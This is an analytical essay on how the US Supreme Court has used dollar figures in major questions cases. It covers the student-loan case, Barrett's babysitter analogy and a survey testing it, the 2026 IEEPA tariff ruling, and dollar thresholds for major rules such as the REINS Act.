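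The Congressional Budget Office letter from which Roberts took the $430 billion figure also included a cost estimate, but he used a higher one from a university and did not explain why. The plan was large by either estimate, but the choice affected the comparisons he made.

### Ten times the evictions, a third of a budget

Roberts wrote that the cost was ten times the "economic impact" that had triggered the doctrine in the eviction case, and nearly one-third of the government's $1.7 trillion in annual discretionary spending. The table repeats both comparisons with the two cost estimates and adds three others. Kagan supplied the figures for the payment pause and pandemic relief. Total federal spending in 2022 was about $6.3 trillion.

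| Compared with | Amount | At $469–519 billion | At $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental aid in the eviction case | $46.5 billion | 10 to 11 times | Nearly 9 times |
| Annual discretionary spending | $1.7 trillion | 28 to 31% | 24% |
| All federal spending in 2022 | $6.3 trillion | 7 to 8% | 6% |
| Pause on student loan payments | Over $100 billion | Up to 5 times | Up to 4 times |
| All federal COVID relief | Over $5 trillion | About 10% | 8% |

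If a smaller sum was enough in the eviction case, a larger one should be enough here, but only if the two sums measure the same thing. They do not, because the cost of cancelling loans is money the Treasury would lose, while the rental aid was only a stand-in for what landlords lost. If the ban's actual cost was nearer to $7 billion to $26 billion, the rough range for unpaid rent under the two-month order, student debt relief was between 18 and 74 times as large. If one applies the housing providers' own claim of $13 billion a month to the whole life of the ban, debt relief was about three times as large.

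None of these ratios would have changed the answer in 2023, but the comparison creates a problem for later cases. The eviction majority offered $46.5 billion as a rough proxy for the ban's economic effect, and two years later the Court used it as a benchmark. A future court could cite it as the amount at which the doctrine applies, although nobody has shown that it measured the ban's effect or that the Court would have ruled differently at $5 billion.

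Discretionary spending is the part of the budget that Congress sets each year in spending bills. It excludes Social Security, Medicare, interest on the national debt and most of the cost of student loans. Roberts's fraction is therefore better read as a comparison with the amount Congress votes on each year, not as the plan's share of a total that includes it. The comparison has some force, because a single official was committing more than a quarter as much money without a vote.

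The comparison also sets a total beside an annual amount. The government would have lost the repayments over about thirty years. The Congressional Budget Office expected them to fall by an average of 0.08 percent of national output a year over the first decade, or roughly $21 billion in an economy of $26 trillion. That is a little over 1 percent of annual discretionary spending. Roberts could reply that federal budget law records the whole cost of changing a loan in the year of the change, and that Congress does not reconsider a borrower's debt once it is cancelled. Both are good reasons to use the total, but weaker reasons to divide it by one year's spending without saying so.

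Roberts could have compared the plan with the loan programme itself, as Scalia had compared permit costs in *Utility Air*. Federal student loans totalled $1.6 trillion, so the Secretary was cancelling about 27 percent of that debt. This percentage compares student debt with student debt, and it bears directly on whether he was modifying a lending programme or turning part of it into grants.

### Benefits and burdens

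The government argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply because it concerned the power to regulate. When an agency handed out benefits, the government said, the reasons for caution were weaker because nobody's liberty was at stake. This was a serious argument, since FDA's tobacco rules, the eviction ban and the vaccination rule had all told private parties what to do, while canceling a loan required nothing of the borrower.

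Roberts answered that the Court had never drawn that line. Control of public money is one of Congress's most important powers, and he thought it would be odd if separation-of-powers concerns disappeared whenever the executive gave money away. An agency that wants to start paying people normally needs Congress to appropriate the money, but the Treasury had already lent this money. The Secretary only had to stop collecting it, so Congress never had to pass a spending bill for the plan.

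Roberts also cited *King v. Burwell*, the case on health insurance tax credits. *King* shows that a benefit programme can raise a major question. It gives less support for ruling against an agency once a question is major, since the agency won that case on an ambiguous text. Barrett's concurrence lists *King* among the cases in which the Court "blocked" an agency, but the credits stayed available in every state, as the agency had wanted.

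The answer on benefits also does not fit easily with Justice Gorsuch's test from the year before, which was whether an agency's action required private parties to spend billions of dollars. Cancelling debt requires no private spending. Gorsuch joined Roberts's opinion in full without mentioning the difference.

Kagan warned that by the next year the Court might use a test of this kind to find that the health secretary could not run Medicare under a broad delegation because of its enormous "economic impact". No one has suggested that Medicare itself lacks clear authorization. But nearly every significant decision within a programme of that size moves billions of dollars, and if the sum alone can trigger the doctrine, officials would need specific permission for decisions they have made for decades.

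### Whether the sum changed the result

Writing for the majority, Roberts said in a footnote that the text alone ruled out the plan and that the major questions doctrine was an additional ground. Barrett agreed that the doctrine reinforced the conclusion but was not necessary to it. Kagan wrote that a court confident in its reading of a statute explains it and "hits the send button", and she took the majority's added section on the doctrine as a "tell" that it lacked that confidence.

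By the majority's own account, then, the plan's cost did not decide the case. But the dispute over the statute's wording was close enough that the cost probably influenced how the justices read it. Roberts could not believe that the Congress of 2003, if asked, would have said the Secretary could cancel $430 billion in student loans as a pandemic wound down. Kagan thought the same Congress would surely have said he could give more relief when an emergency had done more harm.

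Roberts and Kagan are probably both right about how Congress would have answered their questions. Roberts asked about a fixed sum, and Kagan asked about the size of the relief relative to the harm. She made the same comparison in response to the majority's reliance on past practice, arguing that earlier waivers were modest because the earlier emergencies were, while COVID had led the government to spend over $5 trillion on relief.

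The Act has a limit that works like Kagan's ratio, since relief must be necessary to keep borrowers from being worse off because of the emergency. Roberts observed in another footnote that the Secretary would face "a daunting task" in proving this, because the government had earlier decided that a pause on payments was enough, but he did not rest the decision on that point. Kagan disagreed with him about the evidence, but she said this would have been a far better ground because it would have left the Act usable in the next emergency. The Court would then have had to ask how badly the pandemic had damaged borrowers' ability to repay, and the legality of a cancellation might have depended on its size relative to that harm.

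The remaining signs that Roberts cited had little to do with cost. Congress had considered more than 80 student loan bills in one two-year term without enacting a plan like this one. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House and a member of the President's party, had said in 2021 that the President could postpone repayment but that forgiveness required an act of Congress. The department's lawyers had said much the same in January 2021 and reversed themselves after the administration changed.

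### The babysitter and the credit card

Barrett wrote separately because she took seriously the criticism that the doctrine conflicts with textualism, which holds that judges should give a statute the meaning an ordinary reader would find in it. A rule that makes judges reject a statute's best reading because the stakes are high does conflict with that commitment, and Barrett said she would not adopt such a rule if it were new. She instead saw the doctrine as a description of how a sensible person understands an instruction that gives power to someone else.

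She started from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Agents may do what they reasonably understand the principal's words and conduct to authorize, given past dealings, the customs of the trade and the nature of the principal's business. In her example, a grocer who normally keeps 200 apples in stock tells a clerk to go to the orchard and buy apples for the store. The instruction sets no limit, but the clerk has no authority to buy 1,000, because the grocer would have been more explicit about such an unusual purchase.

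Barrett then gave the example of a parent who is leaving for the weekend, hands a babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children on a road trip to an amusement park, where they ride rollercoasters for two days and spend one night in a hotel. Barrett accepted that the trip might comply with the literal instruction, but she thought it highly doubtful that it matched a reasonable understanding of it. Ordinarily, permission to spend money on fun covers ice cream or the cinema.

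Other facts could make the same trip legitimate. The parent might have left tickets to the park on the counter, shown the babysitter where the suitcases were, or mentioned a budget of $2,000 for the weekend's entertainment. The babysitter might have taken the children on such trips before, or might be their grandparent. If one parent had left the children with the other, nobody would ask about authorization, because parents share authority over their children. Barrett's version differs from a rule that demands an explicit statement because, in all these cases, the parent doesn't have to say "you may go to the amusement park".

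In the apple example, only the quantity is unusual, and Barrett judged it against what the grocer usually stocks. Buying 1,000 apples would be routine for a shop that keeps 5,000. The babysitter's trip costs more than ice cream, but it also takes young children away from home overnight, so the example doesn't show how much of the reader's unease comes from the cost. The only sum of money in it is the $2,000 budget, which widens the babysitter's authority because a principal who names a large budget has planned for large spending.

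Kagan thought that Barrett's approach, applied fairly, favoured the government. Barrett had named two signs of overreach, a mismatch between a minor provision and a major power, and an agency working outside its field. Kagan found neither, because the power to waive or modify was the whole point of the HEROES Act and student loans were the Secretary's ordinary business. Barrett conceded the second point, but answered that the doctrine was not "an on-off switch" and that Congress does not lightly delegate a programme of this "scope, cost, and political salience". Since the agency was acting in its own field under its own emergency statute, she relied more heavily on the plan's size and novelty than she would have in the eviction case.

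### A survey of ordinary readers

Barrett's example is a claim about what people think, so it can be tested. Tobia, Walters and Slocum (2024), in *Major Questions, Common Sense?*, ran two experiments with American adults recruited online. They preregistered their hypotheses and analyses, and took their scenarios from the doctrine's defenders to avoid accusations of choosing convenient ones.

The first experiment concerned a different defence of the doctrine, which the law professor Ilan Wurman developed from an example in philosophy. Bob wants to deposit some money on a Friday, but the queue is long. He says he knows the bank will be open on Saturday, because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on the deposit, most people would agree that he knows. If a very important cheque will bounce unless the money arrives before Monday, some philosophers think he no longer does.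 Wurman argues that statutes work in the same way, so words that are clear enough for a small matter are less clear for a large one.

Of the 469 people in the analysis, 95 percent said that Bob's claim to know was true when the stakes were low, and 86 percent said so when they were high. On a stricter question, whether Bob knew or only thought he knew, 78 percent said he knew when the stakes were low and 66 percent when they were high. People were a little less likely to say that Bob knew when the stakes were high, though most still did.

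The researchers then showed each person one of four notices from the bank's website, ranging from "The bank is open on Saturdays" to "The bank is open during regular business hours", and asked whether it was clear about Saturday. The stakes made no detectable difference for any notice. Each combination of notice and stakes had only about 60 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it doesn't support the idea that a text becomes less clear when more depends on it.

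The second experiment used the babysitter example. All 475 people in the analysis read that a parent handed a babysitter a credit card and said, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend." Each then read one of five endings, said whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction, and rated how reasonable the response was from 1 to 7.

| What the babysitter did | Share who saw a violation | Average reasonableness |
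|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a film to watch with the children | 0% | 6.84 |
| Played card games and did not use the card | 49% | 5.83 |
| Took the children to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel | 8% | 4.68 |
| Rented a film that only the babysitter watched | 85–89% | 3.32 |
| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator to the house | 10% | 3.12 |

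(For the film that only the babysitter watched, the article gives 89 percent in its table and a result equivalent to 85 percent in its text.)

More than nine in ten people thought that the amusement park trip followed the instruction. They rated it less reasonable than pizza but still above the middle of the scale, which is hard to reconcile with Barrett's "highly doubtful". Nine in ten said that even the alligator complied, though people thought it unreasonable. Many more people objected to the babysitter who spent nothing than to the one who paid for a hotel. Tobia and colleagues concluded that ordinary people read broad delegations broadly and do not limit them to the most reasonable actions.

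The results count against Barrett's example, but less decisively than the percentages suggest. In the study, the parent told the babysitter to use the card, which invites spending, whereas Barrett's parent handed it over and spoke only of fun. The researchers also left out the phrase "road trip" and gave no prices. Every version ended by saying that the children had fun, so readers knew the babysitter had done what the parent asked. Most importantly, following an instruction is not quite the same as having authority. A clerk who buys 1,000 apples has followed the instruction to buy apples, but the grocer may still refuse to pay for 800 of them. The reasonableness question is closer to the test in agency law, and on it the trip scored more than two points below the pizza.

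### Replies, and the option of asking

One law professor, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, still agreed with Barrett's intuition. He thought a road trip with a hotel stay would need express authorization, though a regular nanny might have more latitude than an occasional babysitter. He wondered whether the survey made him an outlier. Another contributor to the blog called the article important, although he had defended the doctrine by arguing that people expect clearer permission for broad grants of power than for narrow ones.

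Critics objected in print that the bank study was meaningful only if participants were sensitive to the stakes, and that only parents' views of the babysitter should count. Tobia and colleagues ran a further study, part of it limited to parents, and did not change their conclusion. They also accepted that their evidence does not address some defences of the doctrine. Gorsuch's view that the Constitution requires Congress to make the largest decisions, for example, does not depend on how people answer a survey about babysitters. Barrett also relied partly on the Constitution, arguing that an informed reader knows who holds legislative power and interprets a delegation accordingly.

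The same article reviews earlier research on stakes and knowledge, which is mixed. Most studies, covering thousands of people in many countries, found that high stakes had little or no effect on whether people credit someone with knowledge. The effects were larger when researchers asked about conduct. In one experiment, people imagined telling a classmate that they knew their joint paper had no typing errors. After learning that the classmate's scholarship depended on the grade, 76 percent stood by the claim, compared with 94 percent of those who heard only about her taste in music. A study of Chinese participants found that stakes changed judgements about how to act but not about what someone knew. Another study found that people wanted more checking when more was at stake.

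If that pattern holds for instructions, a large sum gives the babysitter a reason to phone before booking the hotel, even though the parent's words are just as clear. Phoning takes almost no effort, whereas the Secretary would have had to ask Congress for a new statute. Kagan argued that his emergency power was broad because Congress had passed the HEROES Act so that he would not have to wait for one.

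## Tariffs, 2026: trillions of dollars and only three votes for the doctrine

In February 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that an emergency statute does not let the President impose tariffs. The President's claim of emergency power was far larger than the one behind the student loan plan. Chief Justice Roberts cited figures of $4 trillion and $15 trillion from the government's own brief to show that the question was major, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion.

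### The emergency statute and the tariffs

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) applies when the President declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. It lists nine verbs for what he may do, including "regulate" and "prohibit", and eleven kinds of dealing in foreign property, including "importation". It does not mention tariffs or duties. The government relied on "regulate" and "importation", which are sixteen words apart.

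President Trump declared one emergency over illegal drugs and another over trade deficits. In February 2025 he announced duties of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10 percent on most goods from China. In April he added a duty of at least 10 percent on imports from almost every trading partner, with higher rates for dozens of countries. The rates changed often. Less than a week after setting the trade-deficit duty on Chinese goods at 34 percent, he raised it to 84 percent, and a day later to 125 percent. With the drug-related duty, which had risen to 20 percent, the total on most Chinese goods came to 145 percent.

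No President had used IEEPA to impose tariffs before. Seven small businesses and twelve states challenged the tariffs in two lawsuits. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears trade cases, ruled that the statute did not authorize these tariffs, which had no limit on their scope, amount or duration. Four of its judges said that the statute authorizes no tariffs at all. The Supreme Court also held that it authorizes none, so it did not need to decide whether a tariff's size mattered.

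### Why six justices ruled against the President

Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined the parts of Roberts's opinion that interpret the statute. Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, and that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. Many statutes let officials "regulate" something, but the government could not name one in which that word includes a power to tax. It conceded, for example, that the Securities and Exchange Commission may regulate the trading of securities but may not tax it. IEEPA also covers "exportation", and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so reading "regulate" to include taxing would have made part of the statute unconstitutional.

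The government replied that a President who may prohibit imports may also take the milder step of imposing tariffs on them. Roberts answered that tariffs are "different in kind, not degree" from the other powers in the statute, because they raise revenue. Justice Kavanaugh objected in dissent that the President could now block all imports from China but could not impose even a $1 tariff on them.

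Kavanaugh meant his example as a criticism, but it also shows that the holding does not depend on the amount of money involved. An embargo on Chinese goods would disrupt the economy far more than a $1 duty, yet only the duty is unlawful. The six justices objected that the President claimed a power to impose "tariffs of unlimited amount and duration, on any product from any country", but they were objecting to the power's lack of limits, and the objection would have been just as strong if the President had collected very little.

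Other tariff statutes contain numerical limits, and both Roberts and Kagan relied on them. One caps a temporary surcharge at 15 percent and 150 days. Two more cap duties at 50 percent, and others require an investigation or public hearings first. Congress wrote these limits as rates, periods and procedures, and none that Roberts listed is a dollar total.

### Four trillion and fifteen trillion dollars

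Roberts's argument from the major questions doctrine fills about six pages, and one paragraph of it concerns money. He wrote that the doctrine applies "with particular force" when the executive claims Congress's power of the purse. He noted that Congress had always delegated tariff powers explicitly and with limits, and that no President had found such a power in IEEPA in nearly half a century. He turned to economic and political significance only after making these points.

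Roberts wrote that the government "admits—indeed, boasts" that the tariffs would have astonishing consequences. Its brief pointed to projections that they would reduce the national deficit by $4 trillion, and said that international agreements that relied on them could be worth $15 trillion. "These stakes dwarf those of other major questions cases," Roberts concluded. For comparison, he cited the $430 billion of student debt, the nearly $50 billion in the eviction case, and the "billions of dollars in compliance costs" in *West Virginia v. EPA*.

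The table gives those comparisons and adds a figure from *West Virginia* that Roberts left out. The last column uses the amount the government had collected, which Levin puts at more than $200 billion.

| Earlier figure | Projected $4 trillion | Claimed $15 trillion | Collected, over $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student debt, $430 billion | 9 times | 35 times | About half |
| Rental aid, $46.5 billion | 86 times | Over 300 times | Over 4 times |
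| Lost output by 2040 in *West Virginia*, about $1.5 trillion in 2025 prices | Nearly 3 times | 10 times | About an eighth |

The rental aid was first used as a stand-in for a cost that the parties disputed, and Roberts has since used it as a benchmark in two cases. For *West Virginia* he cited only the "billions" in compliance costs, although his opinion in that case also reported a projected loss in national output of at least $1 trillion in 2009 dollars. The tariffs look larger than that projected loss, but they hardly dwarf it.

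The tariff figures also measure different things from the earlier ones. The $4 trillion is money transferred from importers to the Treasury. Roberts gave no period for it, but federal budget projections usually cover about ten years, which would make it roughly $400 billion a year. He also did not say what the $15 trillion includes. It could combine promised investment, purchases and extra trade over many years. It cannot plausibly be an annual gain, because the American economy produces only about $30 trillion a year.

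### Claims of benefit as proof

In earlier cases the Court mostly cited an action's costs, such as permit fees in *Utility Air*, compliance costs in *West Virginia* and lost loan repayments in *Biden v. Nebraska*. Both tariff sums are benefits the government claimed for its own policy. Roberts gave no estimate of what the tariffs cost importers or consumers, although importers had brought the lawsuits.

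This fits the test's purpose. If the question is whether Congress would have delegated a decision without saying so clearly, a decision that might make the country much richer is as important as one that might make it poorer. In the workplace vaccination case, the majority considered the 6,500 lives the rule might save only after settling who had authority. In the tariff case, Roberts considered the claimed gains at the start and counted them against the President.

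Using the government's figures also avoids the Court's trouble with the Clean Power Plan, where the choice between an industry study and EPA's estimate changed the cost by a factor of six or more. The government could hardly deny its own projections, but the parties' agreement on the $15 trillion does not make it accurate. The government wanted the tariffs to look valuable and the challengers wanted them to look momentous, so neither had a reason to argue that the figure was inflated.

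The government had cited the sums to argue that courts should read delegations broadly when a statute addresses "the most major of major questions". Roberts replied, "There is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine." Government lawyers now have good reason to describe the next programme modestly, but the President and his officials will still praise it in public, and the Court can quote them, as it quoted the Speaker of the House on student loans. A measure based on such statements partly reflects how much an administration boasts.

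### What the tariffs raised

Levin reports collections of more than $200 billion, which came in over about a year. Roberts cited no figure for collections, and Kavanaugh wrote only that the government might have to refund "billions of dollars". At $200 billion a year, ten years of tariffs would bring in $2 trillion, or half of the projected deficit reduction. The gap may be partly because the tariffs began in stages. A smaller deficit also saves interest, which a projection would include but a total of customs receipts would not.

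When the Court ruled, the government had collected less from the tariffs than the student loan plan would have cost. That comparison is unfair to Roberts's argument, because the loan figure was a single total and the tariffs had no end date. Ten years of receipts at $200 billion a year have a present value of about $1.7 trillion at a 3 percent discount rate. That is four times the student loan total, but less than half the margin that the $4 trillion figure suggests.

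Revenue is also a misleading measure of the effect of a very high tariff, such as the 145 percent on Chinese goods, though it is a fair guide to the effect of a low one. Suppose Americans import $100 billion of a product duty-free each year, and each percentage point of duty reduces those imports by $1 billion. A 10 percent duty leaves $90 billion of imports and raises $9 billion. A 90 percent duty also raises $9 billion but leaves only $10 billion of imports. A 100 percent duty ends the imports and raises nothing.

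The sum at stake also depends on what the President could have done without IEEPA. Kavanaugh thought other statutes might justify most, if not all, of the same tariffs after a few more procedural steps. If he was right, the disputed power was worth much less than $4 trillion, because most of the revenue would have been available anyway. Roberts declined to speculate about those statutes.

### How the justices divided

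The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) notes that only the parts of Roberts's opinion with majority support are binding precedent. His section on the major questions doctrine, including all of its dollar figures, is a plurality opinion, joined by fewer than five justices.

| Justices | Does IEEPA authorize tariffs? | Does the doctrine count against the President? |
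|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Yes, because he needs clear authorization and has none |
| Sotomayor, Kagan, Jackson | No | They found no need to use it |
| Thomas, Alito, Kavanaugh | Yes | No, because the authorization is clear, and because the case concerns foreign affairs |

According to Gorsuch, the dissenters accepted that the tariffs had major economic and political significance. Six justices therefore treated the question as major, and they split three to three on whether the President should win. The other three, who did not use the doctrine, cast the deciding votes. Some justices looked for clear authorization partly because of the money involved, but the amount could not settle whether IEEPA provided that authorization.

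### Kagan's ordinary reading

Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, wrote that the government's arguments failed the normal test of statutory interpretation, so she did not need a stricter one. She combined the statute's nine verbs with its eleven objects to get 99 powers. Regulating imports is one of them, and none of the other 98 raises revenue. A power to "regulate" imports by taxing them would therefore be "the odd man out", while a quota or a quarantine would fit with the rest.

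She also thought the government's reading would defeat the limits in the other tariff laws. A President who faced a cap of 15 percent for 150 days could escape it by identifying a foreign threat and declaring an emergency. Eight Presidents used IEEPA between 1977 and 2024, and all turned to other statutes when they wanted tariffs. Jackson wrote separately that committee reports from 1941 and 1977 described a power to freeze or control foreign property, which does not include taxing imports.

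Kagan's method partly overlaps with the doctrine, because she asked, as a matter of common sense, whether Congress had ever delegated such a power or was likely to. Gorsuch concluded that she had all but applied the doctrine herself. He pointed out that she had read broad words generously in the cases on evictions, vaccination, power plants and student loans. She replied that she was not a convert to the doctrine.

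The two positions differ when the best reading of a statute favours the executive. Kagan would uphold the action, however large, while Gorsuch would still require clear words. The tariff case did not test that difference, because Kagan thought the best reading was against the President.

### Gorsuch and Barrett

Gorsuch wrote 46 pages in defence of the doctrine. In 2022 he had proposed that an action is economically large if it requires billions of dollars in private spending. The tariffs would easily have met that test, since importers had to pay them, but he did not return to it and relied instead on the history of delegated power.

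Much of that history concerns agents who act for private principals. In an 1841 English case, a mine manager could not borrow on the owner's credit without express authority, even in an emergency. In an 1870 Missouri case, an agent with power to sell casks of whiskey could not promise the buyer compensation if someone later seized them. Both courts compared the act with the agent's usual business, not with a fixed amount.

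Money did matter in one of Gorsuch's examples, because the size of a fee changed the kind of power being used. The town of Cahaba, Alabama, could license liquor sales, and it set the price of a licence at $1,000. In 1857 a court held that so high a fee amounted to a ban, which the town's charter did not expressly allow.

Gorsuch also quoted Lord Camden, an English judge who said in 1765 that the law behind a power should be "clear in proportion as the power is exorbitant". Taken literally, this means a $4 trillion action needs clearer wording than a $4 billion one. The test in *West Virginia* has only two categories, ordinary and extraordinary, and neither Roberts nor Gorsuch explained how much clearer the wording must be for larger sums.

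He also urged caution because Congress may find it hard to undo a mistake. A private principal can dismiss an agent who goes too far, but Congress would have to pass a new statute to take a power back from the President, and he could veto it. By this reasoning, a modest power that Congress cannot recover might deserve more suspicion than a costly decision that it can easily reverse.

Barrett joined Roberts in full and wrote four pages in reply to Gorsuch, again describing the doctrine as part of ordinary interpretation. He had argued that her babysitter example depends on a legal rule about delegated authority, not on common sense. She answered that she had never claimed common sense alone could explain the cases. In her view, the Court "has not (yet, anyway)" adopted a rule that makes judges reject a statute's best reading, and she declined to support one.

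Gorsuch complained that Barrett had offered no evidence of what people expect when they read a delegation. The survey experiment on her babysitter example had already produced some, though most of it contradicted her view.

### Kavanaugh's dissent

Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, gave two independent reasons why the doctrine did not defeat the tariffs. The first was that IEEPA clearly authorizes them. In 1971 President Nixon imposed a 10 percent duty on almost all imports. His lawyers defended it under an older statute with the same words, "regulate ... importation", and an appeals court agreed. In 1976 the Supreme Court unanimously let President Ford charge fees on imported oil under a power to "adjust the imports". Congress repeated the older statute's words in IEEPA in 1977. Kavanaugh thought everyone at the time would have understood those words to include tariffs.

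This is the dissent's best argument, because it explains why a general word might carry a specific meaning. The majority answered that one expressly limited appeals court decision did not settle the meaning of the phrase, and that the oil statute elsewhere refers to duties. Roberts also noted that Nixon's duty lasted less than five months and had an effective rate of 4.8 percent after exceptions. Those facts weaken the duty as a precedent for tariffs without limit, but they do less to answer the claim that "regulate" can include some tariffs.

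Kavanaugh's other reason was that the Court had never applied the doctrine to foreign affairs, where Congress often gives the President wide discretion. Roberts replied that the government had conceded that the President has no tariff power of his own in peacetime, so any such power had to come from Congress. Thomas added in a separate dissent that Congress may freely delegate its power over import duties because importing is a privilege, not a right.

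### The doctrine's standing after the ruling

The ruling removed the legal basis for many of the previous year's tariffs, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*. According to Levin, by July 2026 the government was still working out the refunds, the President had reimposed some tariffs under other statutes, and opponents were challenging those tariffs in court too.

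The result would have been the same if the tariffs had raised $4 million. The $430 billion in *Nebraska* is therefore still the largest sum that a majority of the Court has accepted as evidence of a major question, and Roberts also said there that the text alone was enough. The tariff figures are too large to help with harder cases, because finding $4 trillion significant doesn't settle whether $5 billion is.

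Levin sees the decision as a sign that the doctrine has weakened. He notes that Kagan gave essentially the same reasons as Roberts, and that nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests he would have decided differently without the doctrine. He calls Barrett's support "nominal at best", since she now treats the doctrine as ordinary interpretation. He still expects the Court to keep the doctrine.

Gorsuch reads the same opinions as a vindication of the doctrine. He says Kagan's group used its reasoning under another name, and that the three dissenters still accept that it comes from the Constitution and puts a "thumb on the scale" against the executive. His claim about Kagan is weak, since she plainly rejected it. His claim about the dissenters is much stronger, since Kavanaugh called the doctrine an important canon and objected to its use on tariffs, not to the doctrine itself.

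The count of three votes therefore understates the support the doctrine would have in a domestic case. Levin is probably right that the doctrine adds little when ordinary interpretation already defeats the executive, as it did here for six justices. The harder test would be a costly domestic rule that a statute, on its best reading, allows but does not clearly authorize. Barrett, by her own account, would uphold that rule, as would Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson. Gorsuch would strike it down, and so would Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh if he describes their views correctly. The outcome would depend on Roberts, who has relied on both common sense and the Constitution without saying which would prevail if they conflicted.

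## Attempts to fix a number, 1981 to 2026

Since 1981, the federal government has used a dollar threshold to identify important rules. A rule with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more is a "major rule", and the agency must do extra work before it takes effect. The threshold does not limit what the agency may decide. Some members of Congress have tried to change that through a series of bills, while judges and scholars have looked for a different, much higher threshold in the Supreme Court's major questions cases.

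### The $100 million line

Lam traces the dollar threshold through fifty years of presidential orders. In 1974 President Ford told agencies to prepare "inflation impact statements" for their rules, but without the threshold that later became standard. President Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 introduced the term "major rule" and the threshold of $100 million a year. Agencies had to analyse the benefits, costs and alternatives of each major rule, and the White House budget office could designate other rules as major. President Clinton's 1993 order kept the threshold. Officials call rules above it "economically significant", although that phrase does not appear in the order.

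Congress then wrote the figure into the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 and the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Under the 1996 Act, a rule is also major if it causes a major increase in costs or prices, or significantly harms competition, employment, investment, productivity or innovation. A major rule normally cannot take effect for 60 days, and Congress can cancel it by passing a resolution, which the President may veto.

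The money test refers to an "effect", so a rule counts if it saves people $100 million a year or moves that much from one group to another. The test is therefore broader than Justice Gorsuch's trigger, which is based on what private parties must spend.

Because the $100 million threshold stayed fixed, inflation and economic growth caused more rules to meet it. What cost $100 million in 1981 would cost about $350 million today. That sum was about 0.003 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1981, and $100 million is about a tenth of that share now. In April 2023 President Biden raised the executive branch's threshold to $200 million and allowed officials to adjust it every three years for changes in GDP. Prices had slightly more than doubled since Clinton's order, so the increase roughly restored the threshold's 1993 value.

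From 2023, the threshold was $200 million for White House review, under President Biden's order, and $100 million for reports to Congress, under the Congressional Review Act. Lam at one point describes the $200 million definition as part of the Act, but a President cannot amend a statute by order. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, so both thresholds were $100 million again.

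Agencies usually issue about 50 to 100 major rules a year, out of some 3,000 rules in total. Lam reads a chart from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, as showing fewer than 20 major rules in most years and more than 50 in presidential transitions. Her figure of fewer than 20 is too low for a full year. The chart probably compares periods of about four months, because a transition lasts about that long.

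### REINS: a vote on every major rule

The REINS Act (Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny) would reverse the default in the Congressional Review Act. A major rule currently takes effect unless Congress votes to stop it. Under REINS, it would take effect only if both chambers approved it and the President signed the resolution, generally within 70 days on which Congress sits. The President could put an urgent rule into force for 90 days while Congress considered it.

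The House passed versions of the bill in 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2023, but the Senate passed none of them. Sponsors reintroduced it in both chambers in early 2025.

REINS would go further than the major questions doctrine. An agency can satisfy the doctrine by pointing to an old statute, provided the statute is clear. Under REINS, it would need Congress's approval for each new major rule, even one that Congress had expressly ordered it to write. Supporters see this as a way to make elected members answer for costly rules. But a single chamber could block a rule by doing nothing, and members would have to judge 50 to 100 technical documents a year.

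The bill's precise threshold would also give agencies a strong reason to estimate low or to split one rule into two. Little depends today on whether a rule will have an effect of $95 million or $105 million a year, but under REINS the difference would decide whether the rule needed an act of Congress. Although the threshold would be easy to state, executive branch officials would still decide which side of it a rule fell on.

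### Kavanaugh's four factors

In 2017 the D.C. Circuit declined to rehear a challenge to the Federal Communications Commission's "net neutrality" rule, which barred internet providers from favouring some traffic over the rest. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented and listed factors for deciding whether a rule is major. The first, as Jonas sets out, is "the amount of money involved for regulated and affected parties". The others are the overall impact on the economy, the number of people affected, and the degree of attention from Congress and the public.

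Kavanaugh attached no amounts to these factors and did not weigh them against each other. He admitted that the test had a "know it when you see it" quality, but thought the net neutrality rule would count as major under any version of it. He called the rule's financial impact "staggering" but gave no estimate.

By counting money for "affected" parties as well as regulated ones, he included higher prices, lost investment and transfers, which Gorsuch's later test mostly leaves out. His money, economy and people factors also overlap considerably. A rule that costs each of 100 million people $50 scores high on all three because it costs $5 billion in total. Public attention is the only factor that can explain *Gonzales v. Oregon*, the assisted suicide case. Jonas notes that 38 people in Oregon died by taking prescribed lethal drugs in 2005, and calculates that even at $10 million per life, the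 total is only $380 million.

Public attention is easier to fake than economic cost. The Federal Communications Commission's 2017 proposal to repeal the net neutrality rule drew about 24 million public comments, but nearly 8 million used email addresses from a website that generates fake accounts. A genuine count can also mislead. The rule on health insurance exchanges behind *King v. Burwell* drew 24,781 comments, yet the Court found deep economic and political significance in that case.

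### Lam's sorting of the cases

Lam examined which economic facts the courts had used in 19 decisions, from an 1897 railway case to *Loper Bright* in 2024, and grouped them under nine headings. These include the number of people and companies affected, the dollar value of activity in the economy and in the regulated industry, compliance costs, and substantial changes to an industry or the nation.

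The headings are useful for finding facts but do not separate the cases, because most cases fall under several. Lam counts the $50 billion in rental aid both as activity in the economy and as activity in the landlords' industry. *Utility Air*, on greenhouse gas permits, appears under most of the headings. Lam acknowledges that more than half of her cases were not decided under the major questions doctrine. Her table has few dollar figures before 2014. The most precise is the $77,000 that seven workers claimed in *Skidmore v. Swift*, a 1944 dispute about overtime.

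Some of her entries need correcting:

- She attributes to the Court the view that "billions of dollars in spending" by private parties calls for clear authorization. That was Gorsuch's concurrence in *West Virginia*, as was the forecast of $200 billion in higher electricity costs.
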